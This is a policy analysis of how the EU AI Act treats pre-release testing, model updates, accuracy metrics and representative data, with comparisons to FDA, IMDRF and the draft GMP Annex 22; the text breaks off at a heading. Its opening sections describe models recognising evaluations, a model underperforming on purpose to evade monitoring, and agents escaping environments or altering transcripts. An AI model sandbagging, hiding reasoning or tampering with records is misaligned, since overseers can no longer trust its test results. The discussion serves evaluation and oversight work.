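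Article 10 of the AI Act can be read as requiring data to reflect the setting in which people will use the system. This helps because realistic tasks give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. But the article regulates data sets, and many clues may come from the tools and surroundings that evaluators build around the data. Real conversations are also hard to reuse. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and the models' judgements still depended on which company's model had taken part in the original.

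Many high-risk systems, such as a mole classifier, don't have this problem. Essay-grading software that receives an essay and returns a mark, with no access to the web or other files, can't look anything up during the test. If it is built on a general-purpose model, it might recognise a test essay, but the provider would need a reason to think this changes the mark. The Act's focus on data is much easier to defend for such systems than for agents.

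### What realistic tests and monitoring recover

Evaluators can partly make up for these problems by making tests more realistic. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent, Codex. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation provides better evidence about coding work than invented dilemmas would.

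But a fall of that size could also occur without any improvement in real use. In the example above, an agent that recognised 60% of tests would delete files in 4% of them. If its successor recognised 80% and was otherwise the same, the rate would halve to 2%. There is no evidence that this happened with Astra, but ruling it out would require knowing how often each model recognised the simulation. OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results and cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

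Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. Their data show that a test can seem realistic in its purpose but not in its origin. GPT-5.4 almost never identified testing as the motivation behind programming tasks from SWE-bench and professional tasks from a benchmark called GDPval, but when asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it nearly always classed them as tests.

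Someone with access to a model's internals can also suppress the signal associated with being tested and run the test again. A large difference between the two results would be a sign that awareness of the test had affected the first. The method is still crude, and Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions can make a model produce empty or broken answers. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts can't use the method.

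Transcript review works fairly well for answers found on the web, because visiting a page leaves a record. The automatic detector that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used found 83% of the leaks that people had identified in one small benchmark. People confirmed about 95% of the leaks it flagged in MedQA. If an agent breaks out of its environment, though, evaluators need a separate record of what entered or left that environment, since the agent may have been able to alter the transcript.

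Review is less dependable for detecting evaluation awareness, which may leave no trace in the text, and it may be getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. Most of these tests included such instructions, so they show what the model can do more than what it tends to do.

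Monitoring real use avoids the failed assumption because the monitored tasks are the ones the claim is about. OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers. The remaining uncertainty is about the monitor's accuracy. If it catches half of all violations and raises no false alarms, a flagged rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%, but the share it catches is hard to estimate if the model can evade the monitor. Under the Act's definition, testing data is used to confirm a system's performance before it goes on the market, and monitoring produces evidence too late for that.

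## One test before release, and models that keep changing

European product law treats a product as a finished article. A company that makes toasters tests the design, declares that it meets the legal requirements and places it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Every toaster the company makes should then match the one it tested. The AI Act applies the same sequence to high-risk AI systems, which providers must test before placing them on the market or putting them into service. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines putting into service as supplying a system for its first use, either to another organisation or for the provider's own use.

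Many AI systems run on a supplier's computers, so the supplier can replace the model for every customer overnight, and a test done before release may no longer be relevant. A toaster's test stays relevant because the manufacturer can't swap the heating element after the toaster is sold.

### What can change after release

Suppose a company sells hospitals software that reads referral letters from family doctors and recommends which patients need an urgent appointment. The company built it on a general-purpose model that another firm, the supplier, runs on its own servers. At least six parts of this software can change.

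| Part | Example of a change | What the software company can see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned parameters) | The supplier retrains the model or replaces it | Nothing, unless the supplier announces the change or names each version |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede each request) | Someone adds a line asking for more caution | Its own prompt, but usually not one that the supplier adds |
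| Retrieval sources (documents the system searches before answering) | A hospital uploads new referral guidelines | Its own collection, but not every change to the live web |
| Memory (notes kept from earlier cases) | The software starts to recall how a hospital handled similar patients | That memory is on, and perhaps the notes, but not their effect on an answer |
| Tools | The software gains access to the appointment calendar | Which tools it connected, but not changes inside another firm's tool |
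| Safety filters | The supplier starts blocking some medical advice | Refusals, but not the rule behind them |

Each of these changes can alter the software's answers, so the system in use may no longer be the one the tester scored.

A system can also get worse when nobody changes it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery. After surgery, another vendor's program uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its program on newer patients, a "high-risk" rating means something different. The alarm program may then receive inputs outside the range on which its vendor tested it, so the original test results may no longer show how well it works.

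Patients and clinical practice change too. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for medical device makers dated 7 April, warns that a model's outputs can become less accurate over time even if the model doesn't change. Freezing the model therefore doesn't guarantee that an old test score still applies.

### When a change is substantial

The AI Act deals with change mainly through the concept of "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if it meets three conditions:

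- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.
- It affects compliance with those requirements, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider had assessed.

The European Commission's *Article 43* then requires a new conformity assessment of the system, even if only its current user will keep using it. Any person or organisation other than the provider that makes the change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

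Without running a test, a provider can't easily tell whether a change meets the third condition. Article 3(23) covers a change that affects compliance, while *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, covers one that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Under the article's narrower wording, a provider might have to retest a system just to find out whether it needs a new assessment. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it, so providers can't safely rely on either reading yet.

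According to CERRE, the Commission's general guide to product rules allows a manufacturer reassessing a changed product to reuse its earlier tests of any aspects that the change did not affect. This works well for separable parts. A toaster with a new plug needs new electrical tests, but the old tests for toxic paint still count. If the referral company only changes how doctors log in, its accuracy score should still be valid. The rule is harder to apply to new weights, because every answer depends on them and nobody can tell in advance which answers will stay the same.

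Whether a change is legally substantial is a separate question from whether the old evidence still holds. CERRE describes a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and it treats the legal status of several later changes as uncertain. Their effects on the evidence are clearer:

- The employer starts using the tool for all its vacancies. The old score is still good evidence for entry-level jobs, but not for the others.
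- The employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. If the provider kept each test applicant's ranking score, it can recalculate the results without a new test.
- The employer retrains the model on the past year's applications, or the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model. The old score applies only to the old version.

Small changes can also add up. If a system starts at 90% accuracy and each of ten updates lowers it by half a point, it ends at 85%. A test on 1,000 items, with its margin of 4.3 points, would probably not detect any single drop. CERRE suggests that authorities could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. Otherwise, it wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. This approach would benefit companies that update often. Apple and Microsoft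 were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, though CERRE states that its research is independent.

### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. According to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the provider must have determined these changes at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation listed in Annex IV. Providers of other systems can also plan for updates, because Article 3(23) excludes any change they foresaw or planned in the first assessment.

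If a system continues to learn, Article 15(4) also requires its provider to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs through a feedback loop. IMDRF recommends the same precaution for medical devices in almost the same words. Suppose the referral software learns from hospital records and underrates the urgency of older patients' symptoms. The hospital then gives these patients later appointments. Fewer of their records show urgent treatment, and the software learns that such patients are rarely urgent. A test before release can't detect this loop, because it starts only when hospitals act on the software's advice.

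The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also moved towards approving changes in advance. In a 2019 discussion paper, it noted that the AI devices it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which give the same result for the same input and do not change with use. A significant change generally required a new submission. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve planned changes through a "predetermined change control plan", and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows its plan can make those changes without a new submission.

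Many language models would not count as locked under the 2019 definition even with fixed weights, because they choose words partly at random and can give different answers to the same letter. European drafters have been more cautious about medicine manufacturing, where draft Annex 22 would limit critical uses to static models.

IMDRF's draft would also allow a plan to cover changes at individual hospitals, in countries that accept such plans. If a hospital chooses settings from a range the manufacturer has already validated, the original evidence covers its choice, but that evidence does not cover a model that the manufacturer retrains on the hospital's own data.

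Under a plan, confidence in later versions depends on how reliably the protocol rejects bad ones. Suppose each update must score at least 90% on 1,000 fresh letters. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, a version with a true accuracy of 86.1% would pass at most 5% of the time. But if the company tried twelve such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 46%. To keep that yearly risk below 5%, the pass mark would have to be 91.3%.

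### Modified models and internal use

General-purpose models have separate rules. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider. According to CERRE, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Computation measures the effort put into a modification more directly than its effect on the model.

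The modifier's duties cover only the modification. The original developer's evaluations are still evidence about the original model, but someone has to show that they also apply to the modified one.

A company may also use a model itself for months before selling it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, writes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. If such use counts as putting a system into service, any test the Act requires before that point must come before the internal use. If it doesn't, a company could run its strongest system throughout its own business before the test was due.

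Pistillo, of the AI evaluator Apollo Research, argues that the Act generally covers internal use, since its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A possible objection is that the Act covers general-purpose models only once they are on the market, and that its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Pistillo answers by citing Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. A model usually needs tools and other software to do useful work inside a company, so the recital would cover most internal use.

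Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But CERRE notes that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk, which cause the most concern.

Article 2(6) also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company might invoke this exception for a model that helps to build the next model. Pistillo argues that the Act treats research aimed at a product separately, and compares this with EU chemicals law, where "scientific research" means small-scale work under controlled conditions. The comparison helps but doesn't settle the question, because the AI Act defines neither kind of research. Pistillo's argument is also weaker for a system that only staff outside the EU use, although the Act might still apply if colleagues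 in the EU used its output.

Companies may also test new versions on the public, by sending some users' requests to a new version and comparing the results with the old one's, or by putting an unreleased model on a public comparison site. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 provides a supervised route for testing high-risk systems in those conditions, which requires a test plan and the informed consent of the people involved. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, extended this route to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. CERRE found no equivalent for general-purpose models. A real-world trial can supply evidence that a laboratory test lacks, because it uses the hospital's current letters and working conditions.

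### A worked example: January, March and May

Suppose the referral software counts as a high-risk medical device and goes on sale in January 2029, after the AI Act's duties for such products have begun. The company tests it on 1,000 new letters that specialists have rated, and it agrees with the specialists on 90% of them. In March, the supplier updates the model. In May, a hospital adds memory so the software can recall how the hospital handled earlier patients.

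| | January: first version | March: updated model | May: memory added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Conformity assessment before sale | New assessment if the first did not foresee the update and it affects compliance | New assessment if the change is substantial, with the hospital as the new provider |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The supplier has the provider's duties | The supplier keeps those duties for the updated model | No new model provider, because nobody changed the model |
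| FDA, if the software is sold in the US | Authorisation, with a change control plan if the company wants one | Follow the plan if it covers the update; otherwise, a new submission if the update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The same rule if the company offers memory as a feature |
| IMDRF draft, not binding | Test on independent data and examine the supplier's update practices | Record the version, check performance and be able to return to the old version | Monitor how the software adapts and control feedback loops |
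| What the 90% score shows | Accuracy between 85.7% and 94.3% on similar letters | The accuracy of the January version only | The accuracy of the January version without memory |

The January score can still help in March if the company can run both versions on the same letters. When the two give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of letters on which they disagree. The company can measure that share without having anyone rate the letters.

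Suppose the versions disagree on 2% of 5,000 recent letters. With a margin of 1.9 points, the true rate of disagreement is at most 3.9%. If recent letters resemble January's, the new version's accuracy is at least

85.7 − 3.9 = 81.8%.

The two estimates behind this figure are both correct at least 90% of the time. The comparison is enough if hospitals need an accuracy of 80%, but if they need 85%, the company must test the new version on freshly rated letters.

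Memory is harder to assess because it makes the software's answer to a letter depend on earlier cases. Two hospitals that start with identical software may soon have systems that behave differently. The company could test the software with several realistic case histories, but the result would be good evidence only for hospitals with similar histories.

It is also unclear whether the duty to control feedback loops applies to a system with memory. The hospital could argue that the system doesn't "continue to learn", since its weights stay the same. But Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and software that changes its recommendations after recalling earlier cases fits that description well.

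### Change control when a supplier hosts the model

A defender of these rules could argue that change control already solves the problem, because the rules allow for models that change. A provider plans for the changes it expects, tests each one, and seeks a new assessment if an unplanned change affects compliance. Under a good plan, the provider would test the March version in March, so it wouldn't have to rely on the January score.

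This is a good defence when the provider controls the model. The maker of a mole classifier that runs on a hospital's own computers decides when to release an update. It can compare the new version with the old one first and restore the old one if the new one performs badly.

With a hosted model, the supplier makes those decisions. If the supplier changes the weights but keeps the model's name, the referral company may not know to start its change procedure. IMDRF lists worse performance after changes to third-party general-purpose models among the risks of AI in medical devices. It advises manufacturers to check a supplier's version history, how often the supplier updates its models and what support it promises.

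CERRE finds that the AI Act contains few rules on how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications. But Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the firms that supply its components. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

The referral company could use that agreement to make change control work. The contract could require the supplier to fix the model version, give notice of changes to filters and hidden prompts as well as weights, and keep both the old and new versions available long enough to compare them. But a small company may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier, and fixing the version only postpones the problem if the supplier eventually retires it.

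Without such terms, the company could send the model the same 150 letters every day and compare the answers with stored ones. If an update changed the answers to 2% of all letters, this check would have about a 95% chance of detecting the change on the first day. But the check works only if the model normally gives the same answer to the same letter, and the update may affect patients before the check detects it.

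The company might instead list "any later version of the supplier's model" as a planned change. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, and a broad definition could spare the company many repeat assessments. But nobody can test a version that doesn't exist yet, so to protect patients, the plan would have to bar the company from using each new version until it passed a specified test. The company could follow that rule without interrupting its service only if the supplier let it keep using the old version in the meantime.

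## Accuracy and representative data for systems built on general-purpose models

To report that software sorts referral letters with 90% accuracy, a company needs a defined task, a known population of letters, and specialists who can mark each recommendation right or wrong. The AI Act's rules on accuracy assume the same three things. Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under Article 15(3), providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires sufficiently representative data. These duties all depend on the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

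A general-purpose model has no such purpose until someone builds a product around it and states what the product is for.

### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

In the Act, "accuracy" means more than the share of answers that are right, so a high percentage alone does not satisfy Article 15. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the Commission's request for harmonised standards describes accuracy as a system's capability to "perform the task for which it has been designed", and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. Providers must also justify their metrics in the technical documentation and report accuracy for particular groups of people.

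Any accuracy figure depends on four choices: the metric, the balance between metrics, the data and the pass mark. For example, two melanoma detection programs might each examine 10,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 90 | 50 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 500 | 50 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 94.9% | 99.0% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 90% | 50% |
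| Precision (share of flagged moles that are melanomas) | 15% | 50% |

Program B has the higher accuracy, but a program that always answers "no melanoma" would also score 99.0%. A has higher recall and B has higher precision, so the provider has to decide how to balance the two. Compared with B, A flags 450 more harmless moles and misses 40 fewer melanomas. A is the better program if one missed melanoma matters more than about 11 false alarms (450/40). Test data cannot show how many false alarms a missed melanoma should count for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that choosing any such number is controversial, because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. They favour reporting the metrics separately, since a combined score hides this judgement.

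Representative data requires a similar judgement. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in each data set. But dividing photographs by two sexes, five age bands, four skin types and two diagnoses gives 80 combinations. A test set of 1,000 photographs would average 12 or 13 per combination, with far fewer for melanomas in small groups. The developer has to decide which groups matter enough to justify collecting more photographs.

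How accurate the program must be depends on its role. If it replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, it should be at least as accurate as dermatologists. Lower accuracy may be acceptable if it only adds a check for people who would otherwise see a family doctor.

The Act's concepts work well here because the provider can write down each choice and an assessor can recalculate the result, even if people disagree about the choices.

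### The missing accuracy standard

A harmonised standard could guide these choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected prEN 18229-2 to be that standard, and expected it to set out procedures and leave the value judgements to providers. In July 2026, however, Portail Qualité listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. DIN's project record, *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency.

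Accuracy has moved to a new draft, prEN 18229-4, and robustness has become Part 5. DIN lists both projects as begun on 4 August 2026, though this date may partly reflect the split of an existing draft. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the AI standards available by the end of 2026, but neither part had appeared by late October.

The accuracy draft covers requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Yet in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asks for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. A text covering uses as different as melanoma detection and recruitment can require providers to justify their metrics, but it can hardly specify the right metric for each use. The Commission also tells drafters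 to reflect the state of the art, meaning consolidated findings that experts accept as good practice. There are many such findings for melanoma detection but few for agents, which are too new.

### Answers without an answer key

Many products built on general-purpose models produce advice, summaries or explanations. Two competent advisers might give the same customer different answers that are both good, so a tester can't judge the software's answer just by comparing it with a stored one.

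In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) examined whether an engineering team working on a system based on a language model could carry out each requirement in Articles 8 to 15 as written. They identified seven gaps and wrote 43 automatic checks to address them. They tested the checks on a marketing-text generator and on a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field. The chatbot, which they classed as high-risk under the Act's entry for creditworthiness, used a small fine-tuned model that searched 84,000 documents before answering.

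| Requirement | Difficulty with generated text | What they found in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | The same question can produce different answers | No record of the randomness setting for each request |
| Training data records (Articles 11 and 53) | Different firms hold different parts of the record | No source for a third of the 42,000 fine-tuning examples |
| Continuous risk management (Article 9) | Behaviour can change while the weights stay the same | No review after weekly document updates or three prompt edits |
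| Human oversight (Article 14) | The system works faster than people can check it | Staff checked 50 of 12,000 daily answers |
| Robustness (Article 15) | The text gives no number for "appropriate" | No attack tests; 8% of 200 trial attacks drew out prohibited advice |
| Foreseeable risks (Article 9) | New abilities can appear unexpectedly | None of 14 listed risks covered an ability gained in fine-tuning |
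| Examination for bias (Article 10) | Free text has no fixed outcome to compare | Three of eight features of the advice varied with the customer's implied background |

Three document updates in six weeks raised the chatbot's rate of false or invented statements on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%. The daily checks would have been a poor way to detect this increase, because 50 answers give a margin of error of 19 percentage points by Hoeffding's formula. A margin of five points requires 738 answers.

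A manual audit by legal and engineering experts had found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the marketing generator. The automatic checks found all twelve and cut the work on the chatbot from 72 hours to 18. This is good evidence that software can collect much of the information an auditor needs. It is weaker evidence about compliance, because the comparison can't reveal problems that both methods missed, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the "failures" depend on their own reading of the Act.

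The checks also show how a provider can turn a vague requirement into a number. For robustness, the required pass rate is

max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop).

Suppose a provider's documentation claims that its system resists 95% of attacks. If the provider allows a drop of 3 points and takes a floor of 90% from a published benchmark, the system must resist at least 92%. An assessor can see and challenge each number. But a provider that claimed only 91% would just have to meet the 90% floor, so lower claims make the test easier.

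To test for bias, Paul and Nandy asked the same question on behalf of different kinds of customer and compared eight features of the answers, such as how cautious the advice was and how strongly it recommended something. This can show that two customers received different advice, but not whether either received good advice, which is what accuracy in the Act's broad sense concerns.

### A representative sample for an agent

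*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 15 fits agents badly because measuring accuracy requires a standard of correctness. The paper's example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local policy, so no single allocation is clearly correct. The duty to perform consistently doesn't help much, because testers usually measure consistency by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time.

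An agent's purpose may also be too broad for test data to represent. Gardhouse and colleagues report that under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough. A provider that didn't exclude those uses would presumably need evidence for recruitment, education, credit and every other high-risk use, each with its own population.

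Even for an agent with a single purpose, it is unclear what the sample should contain. An agent's actions determine the situations it faces later, whereas a mole classifier doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. A tester therefore can't collect a representative set of the agent's steps in advance. Steps recorded from an older version aren't a reliable substitute, because the new version might never reach the same situations.

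The tester can instead sample real requests as starting points, together with the files, permissions and people that the agent would encounter. The agent then works through each task from beginning to end, and the tester marks the whole run. Each run counts once in Hoeffding's formula, as each patient does when a test has several photographs per patient, so a hundred runs of 200 steps each give a margin of 13.6 points. Marking single steps would give more data, but it would measure how often the agent gets a step right rather than how often it completes a task. If a task needs 100 correct steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the agent completes the task only 37% of the time.

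The people who deal with an agent are also part of the sample. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. The first version sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The task was the same, but the customers behaved differently. Customers can also learn from one another how to exploit an agent, so releasing it may make a sample taken beforehand less representative.

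Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most suitable of Article 15's concepts for agents, because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions and needs no fixed right answer. They object that the Act describes it too narrowly, mainly as resistance to technical faults through backups and fail-safes. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows that robustness can be tested only after someone specifies what should stay stable and under which disturbances.

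Two studies tested similar image classifiers in different ways. In one, researchers tested a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate manipulation. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American ones. Success on one test would be little evidence of success on the other.

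Tamponi and colleagues also assume that the tester has already measured normal performance, which again requires a way to grade the agent's work. The tester can avoid part of this problem by checking limits instead of overall quality. For example, the tester can check that an agent never sells a metal cube below cost without knowing the best price for it. Such tests can show that an agent stays within its limits under pressure from customers, but an agent that sold nothing would also pass them.

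### A CV-screening firm that trains nothing

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants using another company's general-purpose model, without training the model further. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this arrangement with staff from a bank. Their example system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form that a computer can compare, scores each applicant and produces a ranked shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The Act lists such software as high-risk, and the firm is its provider.

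The toolkit turns Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. It has not yet been evaluated in user studies, so it is better evidence of what firms must find out than of whether they can.

The Article 10 items on design choices and data sources concern only testing data, consistent with the rule that the data criteria apply only to testing data when development involves no model training. The firm can't be certain of this reading, because somebody did train the model, but the alternative would make the firm responsible for the quality of a web-scale dataset it has never seen.

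Several questions concern the test CVs: their formats and languages, whether they represent real use, who labelled them and how the firm chose the labels. The last question is the hardest. If the label is a recruiter's opinion, software that copies recruiters' prejudices will score well. If the label is later job performance, the firm has data only on people who were hired.

Suppose the firm chooses recruiters' opinions. It collects 2,000 new applications, and recruiters mark them without seeing the software's scores. The software shortlists 170 of the 200 applicants they consider worth interviewing, so its recall is 85%, with a margin of 9.6 points. If 40 of the 200 are over 50 years old, the margin for that group is 21.5 points. A five-point margin would take 738 suitable applicants over 50, or about 7,400 applications from that age group if one in ten is suitable. The firm can look for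 unequal treatment more easily by submitting the same CV twice with only the date of birth changed.

The firm can therefore learn a good deal from the outside, but not everything.

| Question | What the firm can measure | What it needs the supplier to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software read CVs correctly? | Errors in the extracted details, by language and layout | Which languages had little training data |
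| Does it find suitable applicants? | Agreement with recruiters on new applications | Whether training included similar CVs with ratings |
| Does it treat groups alike? | Changes in score when one personal detail changes | What the supplier did to reduce bias, and for which groups |
| Is the ranking stable? | Changes after repeated runs, rewording or hidden instructions in a CV | Planned changes to the model |

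The Act requires the supplier to give the firm only some of the information in the right-hand column. Punzi and colleagues explain that the supplier must give the firm the documentation in Annex XII, which describes in general terms the model, its development and the origin of its data. The fuller account in Annex XI, including the training methods and the reasons for key design choices, goes only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models largely keeps this division. The supplier must also publish a summary of its training content, but this is unlikely to show whether a particular set of CVs was included. The firm can run more tests on an open model's internals, but access to the model doesn't by itself reveal the training data.

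The firm can ask for more in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires with its suppliers. The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any. The 2026 amendment added a stronger duty in Article 25(2). Gardhouse and colleagues explain that when a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk adaptation. Because the duty refers to systems, it would more clearly help a firm that repurposes a finished chat assistant than one that builds on a bare model.

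### When the firm's own test is enough

Paul and Nandy give the best reply to complaints about this gap. They argue that the Act doesn't require a downstream firm to document every item in its supplier's training data. The firm relies on the supplier's summary and documents the layers it controls, such as fine-tuning data and the documents the system searches. For the recruitment firm, those layers would be its prompts, scoring rules and test applications.

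Hoeffding's bound also supports the reply, because it doesn't depend on how the model was trained. A proper held-out test on new applications from the clients' own applicants is valid evidence of average performance for those clients. Such a test works best for a limited task with answers that people can mark, such as extracting qualifications from a CV.

But documentation duties are easier to divide between firms than responsibility for results. Article 15 applies to the whole system, and the firm must answer for the system's accuracy even when an error comes from the supplier's model. The firm's own test may miss such errors. Suppose the model makes a serious error on one CV in 1,000, perhaps because it misreads an uncommon foreign qualification. A test on 2,000 random applications has a 14% chance of including no such CV. If it includes two, they lower the measured accuracy by 0.1 percentage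 points, and the firm may dismiss them as ordinary mistakes. The error would affect about 100 of every 100,000 applicants.

With information about the training data, the firm could guess where the model is weak and collect extra test cases there. Without it, the firm can still ask recruiters which kinds of CV are unusual and test those separately, but it will miss weaknesses that no recruiter would expect. The firm also needs new evidence whenever it enters a different market. A good score on accountants' CVs in Milan is weak evidence of how the system will perform on nurses' CVs in Warsaw, and the firm may not be able to work out from the supplier's high-level documentation how much the performance will change.

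## The draft European rule for AI in medicine manufacturing

The recruitment firm has to test its software from the outside because its supplier discloses little about the training data. European medicine regulators have proposed a stricter rule, under which manufacturers should not use a model with so little disclosed about its training data where an error could directly harm patients.

The proposal is a new annex to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which inspectors use to judge medicine factories. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the July 2025 text, *Annex 22*, with PIC/S, an international association of medicine inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. Its six pages describe a held-out test in more detail than the AI Act, the medical-device principles or the outline of the dataset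 standard. Manufacturers don't have to follow it yet because it is a consultation draft, and the final version will also be guidance.

### Which models the draft allows

The draft covers models in "critical" applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For example, a camera might photograph every glass vial on a filling line while a classifier rejects the cracked ones. The classifier must be static, meaning its parameters do not change during use, and deterministic, meaning it gives identical outputs for identical inputs.

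If operators on busy shifts let doubtful vials through, a classifier that kept learning from their decisions would learn to do the same, and its test score would no longer apply.

Determinism prevents a different failure. Suppose a classifier with random outputs rejects the photograph of a certain cracked vial 90% of the time. If operators may resubmit a rejected photograph twice and accept any pass, the vial gets through

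1 − 0.9³ = 0.271,

or 27% of the time. A deterministic classifier would reject that photograph every time, and investigators could reproduce the decision after a complaint. The held-out test itself does not need determinism. Hoeffding's bound also holds for the average accuracy of a model with random outputs.

A language model from an outside supplier can be static, since the supplier normally fixes the parameters of each version. It usually fails the other condition because it chooses words partly at random. A user can often switch that randomness off, but even then, the draft states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Manufacturers may use them for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs suit the purpose.

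### Test data that developers never see

Clause 6.1 gives a company two ways to keep test data independent. It can collect the data after training and validation, or split them off from a larger pool before training. If it splits a pool, the developers must never have had access to the test portion. The company must restrict access, keep an audit trail (an automatic log of who opened or changed the data) and allow no copies elsewhere. In either case, it must record which data it used for testing, when and how many times.

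For the vial classifier, these controls stop an engineer from noticing that the test set has many hairline cracks near the neck and adding similar pictures to the training data. The record of uses would show whether a team had tested 30 versions on the same vials and kept the best. The draft sets no limit on the number of tests, but clause 6.1 bars test data from development, so a team that revises its classifier after a failed test arguably needs new vials. Clause 6.4 also covers the physical objects, so a new photograph of a vial that appeared in training does not count as new test data unless the features in question are independent.

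Under the draft, staff who have seen the test data should not train or validate the same model. A small factory may be unable to arrange this, so the draft has a fallback called the "4-eyes principle", which lets someone who might have seen the test data work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not. This is weaker because the colleague may not recognise when a choice is based on a memory of the test data. The draft covers two of the four meanings of independence well, item separation and separation from development choices, and covers statistical independence in part. It also separates testers from developers, but lets both work for the same company.

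None of these controls covers a supplier's training data. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) argues that a manufacturer using an outside language model cannot prove that its test cases, or functionally identical documents, were absent from the model's web-scale training data. This is true of functionally identical documents but not always of the test cases themselves, because clause 6.1 lets the manufacturer use incident reports written after the model's training ended.

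To run that test on a hosted model, the factory has to send it the reports, which puts copies on the supplier's computers. The ban on copies is in the clause on split data, so it may not cover reports collected later. But the factory can't safely reuse those reports to test the next version unless a contract stops the supplier from training on them.

### Reasons and confidence scores

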